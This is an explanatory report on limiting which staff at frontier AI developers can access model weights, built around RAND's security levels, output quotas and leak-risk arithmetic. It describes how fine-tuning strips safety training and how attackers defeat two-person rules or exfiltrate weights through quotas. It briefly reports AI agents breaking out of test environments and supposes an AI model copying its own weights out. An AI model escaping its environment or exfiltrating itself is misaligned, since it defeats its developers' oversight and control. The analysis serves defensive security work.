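# How Many Staff at Frontier AI Developers Need Direct Access to Model Weights

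## What weights are and what counts as access to them

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the learned numbers used in those calculations. Training software sets them by feeding the model an enormous amount of text and adjusting every weight slightly, over and over, until the model predicts the text well. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves.

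A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell the use of the models over the internet. Their staff still have to train, study, test and run the models. How many of them need to read the weights is partly a security question, because anyone who can read the weights can usually copy them, and an outsider can bribe or threaten that person or take over their account. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, considers reducing the number of people with access critical to any defence against insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal or leak, or whose accounts an attacker controls.

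### How large the weights are and where copies sit

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 810 gigabytes with two bytes per weight and 405 gigabytes with one. It gives about 1.3 terabytes for DeepSeek v3, another downloadable model from 2024. Makers of closed models rarely publish sizes, so any figure for a frontier model of late 2026 is a guess, though RAND already cited an estimate in the terabytes for OpenAI's GPT-4.

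A terabyte is hard to move unnoticed, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive and crosses a one-gigabit network link in a little over two hours. A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would shrink Llama 3.1 405B to roughly 200 gigabytes.

Every developer has multiple copies of a model's weights. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights at that moment, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Researchers keep copies for experiments. Employees use the model inside the company, and the public service runs on further copies across many machines, some of them in cloud companies' data centres. Because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy, RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research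 and production.

The most valuable weights may be those of a model the public cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that in December unreleased models from the two companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that such a model is probably no easier for an outside hacker to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. This offers little reassurance about insiders, who work with the internal model every day.

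### What a thief gains

Making a model costs far more than running one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (pieces of words). Someone who stole the weights would still need hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. That would stop most individuals, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

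A developer protects the public from its model by monitoring the requests that reach its servers and by training the model to refuse dangerous ones. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explains that both protections fail after a theft because the thief runs the model on machines the developer can't monitor and can train it to stop refusing.

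The second step is cheap and takes only fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. Llama 2 is now an old model, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found much the same in 2025, using a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes.

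Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections without stealing its weights, by using its maker's own fine-tuning service. A maker can inspect the jobs on such a service and close an account, but it cannot recall weights once someone has copied them. Whoever has the weights can also pass on a version without the protections, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

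The leading companies' ability to prevent a theft today is disputed. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not a capable state's hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

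### The grades of access

"Access to the weights" can mean anything from typing a question to having the whole model copied. The table lists kinds of access from least to most and refers to activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. Gradients, which training relies on, measure how much a small change in a weight, activation or input would change the model's error.

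| Grade | What a person can do | An everyday research task |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Send prompts and read the replies | Put 500 test questions to the model and score its answers |
| Fine-tuning service | Upload examples and use the adjusted model, whose weights stay with the service | Train the model to answer in a fixed format |
| Reading activations or gradients | See the model's internal numbers for a chosen input | Record activations on true and false statements and look for a pattern that separates them |
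| Own code under an output limit | Run any program beside the weights, with a cap on how much data may leave | Switch off parts of the model one at a time and bring back a score for each |
| Isolated network | Read and change the weights freely on computers with no outside connection, in a guarded room | Step through a faulty layer with a debugger and inspect the raw numbers |
| Unrestricted reading | Load the weights on an ordinary networked machine | Open the latest checkpoint and plot how its weights have changed since the last one |
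| Copy permission | Authorise a further full copy | Place a checkpoint in a new data centre so that an experiment can start there |

Most outside evaluators can only send text to a model and read its output, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access. Even a serious lapse at this level does not give anyone the weights. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used the models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models. This access stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

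For the entries in the middle of the table, what the software returns matters more than the label. RAND gives the example of a function that reads out a single weight by its position. It looks harmless, but a user can run it repeatedly until they have extracted the whole file. A tool for reading activations could have a similar flaw, so restricted interfaces, software that lets people use the weights but not read them out, need careful design.

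Direct access in the strict sense, or unrestricted reading, means that a person can read the weights with no limit on what leaves the machine. RAND also uses the phrase for work inside an isolated network, where people can see just as much but can take away only what they memorize or write down. The two differ enormously in risk, so a figure for "direct access" means little unless we know which one it covers. Staff can also have direct access without anyone having decided to grant it. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users the full weights.

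Copy permission, the last grade on the list, differs from the others because it is an authority rather than an ability. An executive may approve a new copy without being able to open one, while a researcher with unrestricted read access can make a copy without approval. Adding the two groups together, or reporting only the smaller, gives a misleading total. RAND sets separate caps of 20 people for copying, 50 for the isolated network, and 100 for code under an output limit.

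### Why one company can give several true numbers

A hypothetical developer has 2,000 employees, all of whom can chat with its newest model. Three hundred can send it fine-tuning jobs and 120 can record its activations. Forty can open its latest checkpoint on a networked machine, and five may approve a new copy. Another 25 people, all system administrators, have no permission to read the weights but could grant it to themselves. Permissions expire after a week, and 110 people have held direct access over the past year. The previous model sits on an older server that 250 researchers can read. If a regulator asks how many people have access to the company's model weights, the company could defend an answer of 5, 40, 65, 110, 250 or 2,000.

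The step from 40 to 65 reflects the difference between authorised access and technical ability. Authorised access is what the rules permit a person to do. Technical ability is what that person's accounts and physical position make possible, whatever the rules are, and it is what matters to an attacker who has taken over an account. RAND's list of sensitive interactions includes reading the weights and interacting with code that can reach them or with any configuration file that affects the system's security. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure, proposing to limit how many people can "unilaterally access model weights". That measure would exclude an engineer who needs a colleague's approval every time, though a count of authorised staff would include them.

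The number of people with access also depends on the period counted. From its third security level upwards, RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access, so people must renew their permissions periodically. A developer that follows this advice can truthfully report that no one has persistent access, even if dozens of people could get access within hours. Two more informative figures are how many people had access during a recent period, such as the last three months, and how many could get it on request.

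The number of people with access also depends on which models are counted. In November 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's frontier model, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed its weights as protected. OpenAI had by then published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone with enough disk space can download. It also sold fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which let customers adjust those models without receiving the weights. A figure for "frontier weights" leaves out all older and smaller models, and it may leave out an unreleased successor as well. Some of the omitted models may be harmless, but Nevo's main worry is misuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

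A count of employees also misses people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cautions about its own staffing data that companies differ in how much work they outsource. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that in 2024 Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a separate safety organisation. The term "employee-level" leaves unclear whether that included reading the weights, but a payroll count would have missed Greenblatt either way. Technicians at a cloud provider may have physical access to the machines that hold a model without having permission to use the model. It is disputed which of these people are insiders.

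AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks independently, complicate the count further. An agent working under a researcher's account can do whatever the account can do, and one researcher may run dozens of agents. Agents may also gain abilities that nobody meant to give them. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A register of accounts, unlike a register of people, would at least show the agents that have their own accounts.

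### Who works with the weights

Six groups of technical staff have some claim to access. Companies define these groups differently, and at a small developer one engineer may belong to three of them.

- Pretraining staff run the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data.
- Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning staff train the finished base model further, on chosen examples and by rewarding good answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them.
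- Interpretability researchers study the weights and activations to find out how the model arrives at its output.
- Evaluation staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it is dangerous.
- Training infrastructure engineers build and repair the clusters and software on which training runs, and look after the checkpoints.
- Serving engineers run the finished model for customers and colleagues, and make it faster and cheaper.

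## How many people RAND says should have access, and why

In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Sella Nevo and five colleagues that gives figures for how many of these people should have access. Its five security levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 people mentioned earlier belong to SL3, the first level that covers insiders. SL3 also allows nobody unrestricted read access. These figures are the authors' judgement after interviews with experts, who disagreed about how few people should have access.

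### How RAND made its benchmarks

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to the study's chapter on method, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six handled information security for national security bodies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

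RAND first sorted attackers into five grades by skill, staff and money, from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw that nobody has reported. It then asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method. Finally, it placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters.

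That procedure explains why limits on staff numbers begin at SL3. Bribery and extortion scored 1 for the two weakest grades of attacker and 4 for the next grade up, which includes criminal syndicates. But the scores can't be used to choose between a limit of 50 people and one of 150. For such details, RAND went back to the experts repeatedly and looked for reasonable compromises where their advice conflicted. RAND gives no calculation behind the figures of 100, 50 and 20. Its published interview questions cover attacks, defences and how the defences affect productivity, but none is about how many employees need the weights for their work.

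The study's claim about need also has little support. It states that most uses of the weights "do not require flexible read access to the full weights", in a passage on why weights are easier to protect than a model's design. To support this, it describes restricted interfaces that could do the same jobs, but it does not go through a research team's tasks and count those an interface could handle. The claim may well be right, but the groups of staff differ enough that it needs checking for each one.

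RAND expects to correct these benchmarks over time and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### The three caps at SL3

The caps in the study's appendix apply to three kinds of access:

- **Arbitrary code with limited output:** 100 people.
- **Direct access in an isolated network:** 50 people.
- **The ability to make copies of the weights:** 20 people.

SL3 forbids unrestricted reading of the weights, so none of these figures is a cap on it. Even authorised users may reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying harder. RAND rules out direct read access to any copy because it "enables trivial copying". So no researcher may open a checkpoint on an ordinary networked machine. The hypothetical developer described earlier, where 40 people can do that, would fail SL3 even though it has fewer readers than RAND allows in the isolated network.

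RAND does not say whether one person may count towards more than one cap. The total is 100 if everyone in the two smaller groups also belongs to the group of 100, and 170 if the groups do not overlap. Neither total includes people who only exchange text with the model or people who use interfaces the security team has approved, for example for fine-tuning. RAND would restrict the approved interfaces to trusted researchers with a concrete need, but it does not cap their number. A developer could therefore meet SL3 with several hundred staff doing serious work on a model.

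The study gives no reason for the order of the caps either, but the order is consistent with how much harm one person could do. Someone whose code runs under an output limit would need a long time to get the weights out, and someone in an isolated network would have to smuggle a storage device past the guards. Someone who can make copies might put the entire model in a badly protected location in a single step.

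Elsewhere in the appendix, RAND suggests a hard limit on the number of researcher accounts with an output quota, "for example 50 accounts". That is half of the 100 people it would allow this kind of access. The two figures are compatible if only half the approved people hold a quota at any time, but RAND doesn't explain this. The caps are best read as rough sizes, since nothing in the study supports treating 100 as safe and 110 as unsafe.

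SL3 also restricts what people on these lists can do alone. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause significant delay. Everyone with access goes through extensive screening every six months. No outside service may have access to the weights.

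### What changes for staff at the other levels

SL2 does little to limit how many people can access the weights. RAND restricts sensitive access to "relevant employees", but that includes the full development team. Researchers may copy the weights to a separate server, and the company may lose track of some copies inside its network, provided that it searches for copies that break the rules or has a mechanism to prevent them. Staff must log in with hardware security keys, the weights must stay off laptops, and the system must record every sensitive interaction. A company could meet these conditions with hundreds of people able to read the weights. However, RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

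SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers. It sets no new cap on the number of people with access, but the SL3 caps still apply because each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The weights are kept in their own guarded facilities, and staff must leave their phones and laptops outside. Nobody can enter alone or in a pair without further approval. Hardware limits the output of every connection, including those that serve customers. People with direct access go through a reliability programme comparable to the American one for staff who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring of their behaviour. The security team grows to about 100 people. At SL3, the minimum is two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger.

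At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, however trusted they are. RAND expects training and any research that needs direct access to move to a completely isolated network. The public product would run on purpose-built, tamperproof devices that cannot output the weights. The company would also physically protect people who handle sensitive material, for example with security guards, to make it harder for criminals or foreign agents to threaten them.

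The study does not discuss whether 50 places on the isolated network would be enough at SL5. They may be plenty at SL3, where the network is only for the few people whose work fits no other interface. At SL5, the model would also have to be trained on that network. If the cap of 50 still applies, as implied by RAND's rule that each level includes the requirements of the lower ones, training engineers and researchers would compete for the same places. Either the cap would have to rise, or most of these people would have to submit their work through someone else. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being.

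### The experts' disagreement

RAND calls the number of people authorised to access the weights "a particular point of disagreement". Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said that such a cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified. RAND does not report how many experts held each view, or whether security specialists and AI researchers took different sides.

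The replies make three separate claims. A cut is unnecessary if other defences keep the weights safe even when many people have access. It is unfeasible if people can't do their jobs without reading the weights. It is unjustified if they can, but the work slows down so much that the extra security isn't worth it. A trial in which one team works without read access for a few months could show whether the cut is feasible and how much it slows the work. It would reveal much less about whether the cut is necessary, because that depends on attacks that may never happen or may go unnoticed.

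RAND responds that better interfaces greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. That is plausible, but the interviewees disagreed about the interfaces too. Some thought that limiting output was an incredibly useful defence that barely hindered legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and severely harmful to that work. Anyone who holds the second view has little reason to accept the caps, because the largest cap applies to people who work under an output limit.

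In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies Nevo thought took security most seriously, and called this "way too much". But Nevo also accepted that the companies "genuinely do in some sense need hundreds of people" to have access to do their jobs, and gave model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers as examples.

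The two statements are consistent if these people need to use the weights but do not need to read them. Nevo recommends putting every copy under central control, reducing the number of people with full read access, and giving everyone else interfaces that do not let them take the weights. Under this plan, several hundred people could keep working with the model while very few, or none, could copy it.

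Nevo gave no exact count and named no company, but had just interviewed fourteen senior people from the industry and was in a good position to know the approximate scale. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind supported the general picture in 2025, writing that many employees end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams help build it. "Hundreds" is therefore credible for 2024, but it is a poor baseline for judging a particular developer in late 2026.

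### Later work on the security levels

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues apply the same five-level scheme to a company's technical know-how. They say their levels extend the 2024 scheme rather than replace it, and they tell developers to meet the appropriate level for weights before adding the new measures. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 therefore remain part of RAND's benchmark.

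Other groups have concentrated on SL5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it that includes personnel security. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier developers, has a more detailed plan and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, first draft, March 2026) would control access through vetting, two-person rules and approved code.

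Their draft sorts staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Any operation on the weights that requires two people's approval must involve at least one person from the top tier. The machines that hold the weights run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively.

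This last rule is stricter than RAND's. An engineer on RAND's isolated network can run whatever code seems useful, whereas the draft standard would require an interpretability researcher to submit each program for testing and wait. No one could explore the weights freely, so the number of people with access would matter less than who approves the code. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 or would need the government's help.

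### The chance that at least one person leaks

In the interview, Nevo argued for a short list with a hypothetical in which the head of a frontier developer tries to name 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. Nevo thinks nobody could do it, because the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and outsiders may bribe employees, extort them or appeal to their ideals. Even if the head of the company succeeded and gave all 50 full read access, the risk would be high. At 98% each, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

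The same reasoning works for any number of people. Call the number with read access *n* and the chance that any one of them leaks *p*. Each person keeps the weights safe with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which means that the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives the result for Nevo's 2% and for a much lower risk of 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

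| People with read access | Chance of a leak if *p* = 2% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 64% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99.996% | 39% |

How much a company gains from a shorter list depends heavily on *p*. At 0.1%, cutting the list from 500 people to 50 reduces the chance of a leak from 39% to about 5%, so the case for cutting is strong. At 2%, the same cut still leaves a leak more likely than not, and even a list of 20 leaves a risk of one in three. To get below 5%, the company could give access to at most two people. If Nevo's guess is anywhere near right, shortening the list is not enough, and the company has to take away the ability to read the weights, as SL3 does.

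By this formula, a company with 50 readers can keep the total risk at 1% only if each reader's risk is no more than about one in 5,000. With 500 readers, the limit is about one in 50,000. No employer can establish that a person's risk is that low. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, although some seem to deter misconduct.

### Testing the argument

Nevo called the estimate "somewhat simplistic", and several of its premises are doubtful. The 2% is a guess that isn't based on data about thefts. If it means 2% a year, it is hard to reconcile with the public record. At a single company where 300 people had access, the chance of a leak within a year would be 99.8%. Yet in 2024 RAND counted only one or two cases in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, at a time when, according to Nevo, hundreds of people had access even at careful companies.

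A government that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record is therefore weak evidence about espionage, though it is decent evidence that few employees post weights on the internet.

The risk also depends on who is after the weights. RAND's experts gave bribery and extortion a score of 4 for the most capable criminal groups, meaning a 60 to 80% chance of success, and 5 for the most capable states, meaning more than 80%. These scores can't be used as values for *p*, because they describe a whole operation against a company with only basic security and count any step that helps the thief as a success, even if the weights aren't stolen. But they suggest that giving the same 50 employees access could be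 quite safe one year and seriously risky the next, if a foreign government decides it wants the model.

Nevo's figure has no time period, and the result depends heavily on which period is assumed. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 50 people is 64% in the first year and above 99% over five years. If 2% is each person's chance over ten years of employment, the chance of at least one leak among the 50 is a little under 10% a year. Anyone who uses the formula to set a limit should state the period first.

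The risk that one person leaks is also not independent of the risk that another does, because people share managers, grievances and political beliefs, and a single event can affect all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a bitter dispute at the company, which would make each of the 50 people 20% likely to leak, and that nobody leaks otherwise. Each person's overall risk is still 2%, but the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, far below the 64% in the table. However, if the dispute does break out, about ten people will want to leak at once.

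Monitoring also lowers *p*, by discouraging people from trying and stopping some who do. RAND recommends telling staff that the company watches all interactions with the weights, to deter them. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. If 2% of staff would try to steal the weights and the company's controls stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful leak among 50 people would fall from 64% to just under 10%.

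A rule that nobody may act alone can lower the risk even more. If a theft takes two willing people, the chance that a list of 50 people includes at least two is 26% when *p* is 2%, and only about 0.1% when *p* is 0.1%. Those two would also have to find each other and get a chance to work together. When *p* is low, the rule protects the weights far better than cutting the list from 50 people to 20. It does little against a cause that affects many people at once, such as the dispute in the example, where the chance that at least two people want to leak remains about 10%.

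Nevo's version of the argument depends on how far the head of a company trusts each employee, but an attacker can also get in through an honest one. RAND recounts that the breach at LastPass, a company that makes password software, began with an outdated media program on an employee's home computer. A recruiter may also lie about who is asking and why. RAND describes how a spy could tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that the plan will slow it down.

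An attacker who controls two accounts can also defeat a two-person rule by using one account to propose a change to the code that guards the weights and the other to approve it, perhaps in the middle of the night. RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4, so that other staff have time to notice and block the change. Thiergart and colleagues mention that an insider could also be an AI model, absent from any staff list, that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

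Finally, the formula covers only theft through people with access. Attackers can also break into the network, tamper with equipment before delivery or find a forgotten copy. If these other routes carry a combined risk of 30% and *p* is 0.1%, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to 20 reduces the overall risk of theft only from about 33% to 31%. A company with 50 people on its list should therefore address the other routes first. With 500 people, its overall risk would be about 58%, and it should shorten the list first.

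Even after these corrections, the argument makes a strong case against giving hundreds of people unrestricted read access, because even a very small risk per person adds up. It doesn't support choosing a limit of 50 over 80, or 20 over 30. It also doesn't directly apply to RAND's caps, because Nevo's calculation is about people who can read the weights freely, and nobody at SL3 can.

### What a short list leaves unprotected

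Even a perfect access list for weights does not protect what staff know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are small enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 said that the attention mechanism, the central idea in modern language model design, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

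If a company cuts the number of people who can read its weights from 500 to 50, the other 450 still know how it trains its models. They keep that knowledge when they leave, even if the company closes their accounts the same day. Output limits don't help either, because people can share what they know without using the company's network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that each team learns only what it needs and no single insider knows everything. This is harder to impose than a limit on read access, since researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

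A thief who steals weights gets a working model immediately, but nothing more advanced. Stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train one. Limiting how many people can read the weights therefore helps most against criminals and smaller states, which could run a frontier model but could not build one. A rival developer or a major power that can train its own models may gain more by hiring one of the 450 than by stealing weights.

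## Ways to use weights without being able to read them

SL3 only works if staff can do their jobs without being able to read the weights. Every route to every copy of the weights must meet at least one of three constraints. People may use only functions that the security team has reviewed, or they may run any code but take little output away, or they may work freely in an isolated network. RAND offers these as recommendations, and a security team may reject some or add others. A developer can also combine them. For example, a researcher might do most of a project through reviewed functions and use the isolated network for one afternoon.

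### Functions that the security team has reviewed

Anyone who has used ChatGPT has used weights without being able to read them. The user sends text, and the server returns tokens, sometimes with logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo suggests giving staff inside the company the same sort of access through perhaps 50 more kinds of interface, each tested by security experts.

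RAND's most detailed example uses two functions to let a researcher train a model further while the weights stay on the server. The researcher sends embedding vectors, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input, to the first function and gets back the values from the model's final layer. On a separate machine, the researcher compares these values with the desired answer and calculates gradients, which give the direction in which the values should change. The second function takes these gradients, works backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, divides the work in a similar way. Developers could add remote tools for reading activations to the same set of functions.

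Researchers can work at full speed with the functions on the menu. Anything new is slow, because a researcher has to specify a function and wait for review. Reviewers may reject it, since RAND requires them to consider what someone could learn from a great many calls, as well as check that the code doesn't copy the weights. For example, RAND would reject a function that lets users supply any loss function (a formula that scores how wrong an output is), runs the model with it and returns the result. Researchers often want to try new loss functions, so the menu will lack some ordinary tools. Nevo says employees complained about this in RAND's interviews.

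The company has to build the functions, staff the reviews and keep paying people to attack the interface. RAND also wants code that touches the weights to use as little outside software as possible. At SL4, it expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other programs, so the company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. SL4 also requires every outside connection to go through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Adding a function then becomes much more expensive, so the company would probably offer fewer of them.

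### Any code, but little output

For more flexible work, RAND describes a server with two connections. Authorised users upload any code and data they like through one, and the other returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour in RAND's example. The limit applies to all output, including charts, logs and error messages, because nobody can reliably tell whether harmless-looking output contains weights in another form.

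A researcher can rewrite a layer, switch off parts of the model or train a hundred variants, and get back a score for each. For results that a person will read, 400 KB an hour is more than enough. That is about 65,000 words of English, or 100,000 four-byte numbers. It works out to almost 900 bits per second, and Nevo argues that people can't take in more than about 100.

Raw data uses up the hourly allowance quickly. If one layer of a model produces 10,000 activations per token and each takes two bytes, the allowance covers that layer's activations for 20 tokens. A 2 MB screenshot takes five hours, and downloading a large fine-tuned model is practically impossible. For charts, Nevo suggests sending only the data points and drawing the chart on the researcher's own computer. Activations have to be analyzed on the server, and the researcher has to decide which summary to bring back. This makes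 debugging harder, because people often don't know what they are looking for until they see it.

RAND says that this option may need new software to send results compactly and to stop people from using up their allowance by accident. The company also needs good analysis tools on the server, or researchers will spend their time waiting.

As an alternative to the hourly limit, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of 1 GB of output to use freely. This is far more generous than the hourly limit, under which the server would need more than three months to send out a total of 1 GB across all its users.

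### How long a limit protects a 1 TB model

As a general rule, RAND suggests keeping total output below a small share of the weights' size, such as 1% a year. For a 1 TB model, that is 10 GB a year. A server that sends out 400 KB an hour without stopping would total 3.5 GB a year, well within the limit. But if 50 accounts each have a quota of 1 GB a month, as RAND also suggests, they can take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of the weights' size and sixty times the limit. Those quotas would satisfy the 1% rule only for a model of at least 60 TB.

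The size of the file also protects it less than it seems to, because a thief could steal a smaller version. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight. If the 1 TB file uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 GB. Many frontier models also consist of several "experts", parts that handle different inputs, and some of these might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. For the 1 TB file, that means 100 GB or less.

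The table shows how long it would take to send out an amount of output the size of one copy of the weights, if someone used the whole allowance for theft and nobody noticed.

| Output allowed | Total per year | Full 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | Tenfold discount, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour for the whole server | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1% of the full size a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
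| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years | 8 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

Even after the discount, the two strictest limits would protect a model for a decade or more, by which time it would be long outdated. RAND argues that quotas, too, would slow theft enough to make it less feasible or less useful. This holds for a thief using a single account, who would need eight years, but is much less convincing for one using all 50, who could steal the model in two months.

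RAND tells developers to base their output limits on the reduced size. If that size is 100 GB, a 1% limit allows the whole company only 1 GB of output a year. The limit of 400 KB an hour would then be more than three times too high, and one researcher could use up the year's allowance in a month. A developer that says it limits output to 1% should therefore state which size it means.

Even with an output limit, the number of people with access matters if each account has its own quota, because a thief who controls more accounts can extract the weights sooner. With the tenfold discount, the time in months is 100 divided by the number of accounts the thief controls. Five accounts would take 20 months, ten would take 10 months, and the accounts of all 100 people whom RAND would allow this kind of access would take one month.

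If everyone instead shares a total cap of 10 GB a year, adding people doesn't speed up a theft, but it leaves less for each person. With 50 users, each gets about 17 MB a month, and with 100 users about 8 MB. A company could combine the two approaches by giving individuals a comfortable quota and stopping all output when the total gets too high. It would have to count all its research servers together, because three servers with a limit of 1% each can together release 3%.

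These times assume that nobody notices the theft, and slowing a thief down is useful mainly because it gives the security team more time to notice. Setting a quota that researchers rarely use up makes theft easier to spot, since an account that reaches its limit every month stands out. Small models are harder to protect. With the tenfold discount, a 20 GB model counts as 2 GB, which one account could take out in two months. RAND accepts that output limits may stop being practical if models much smaller than today's become dangerous.

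At SL4, the limit covers every connection, including those to customers, and RAND suggests a total of 5% of the model's size a year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB. In 2024, Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of text a day, or 12.5 GB, so it would have reached the yearly limit within four days. RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights. If the limit applies to each site separately, ChatGPT would have needed about 90 sites, which together could have released more than 4 TB a year. RAND says setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

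The same limit would restrict the two training functions described above. If the final layer returns 10,000 values per token at two bytes each, training on 2.5 million tokens sends out 50 GB. At SL4 a developer would have to keep more of the calculation inside the protected site.

### The dispute over whether limits work

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts over whether output limits are effective and how much they hinder legitimate work. It doesn't report either side's reasons or how many experts took each side.

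Experts may disagree about how effective these limits are partly because they imagine different ones. A limit of 10 GB a year for the whole company is a very different defence from 1 GB a month for each of 50 people. Effectiveness also depends on what the limit covers. At SL3, it applies only to the interfaces that rely on it, so a badly designed function elsewhere could still release the weights quickly.

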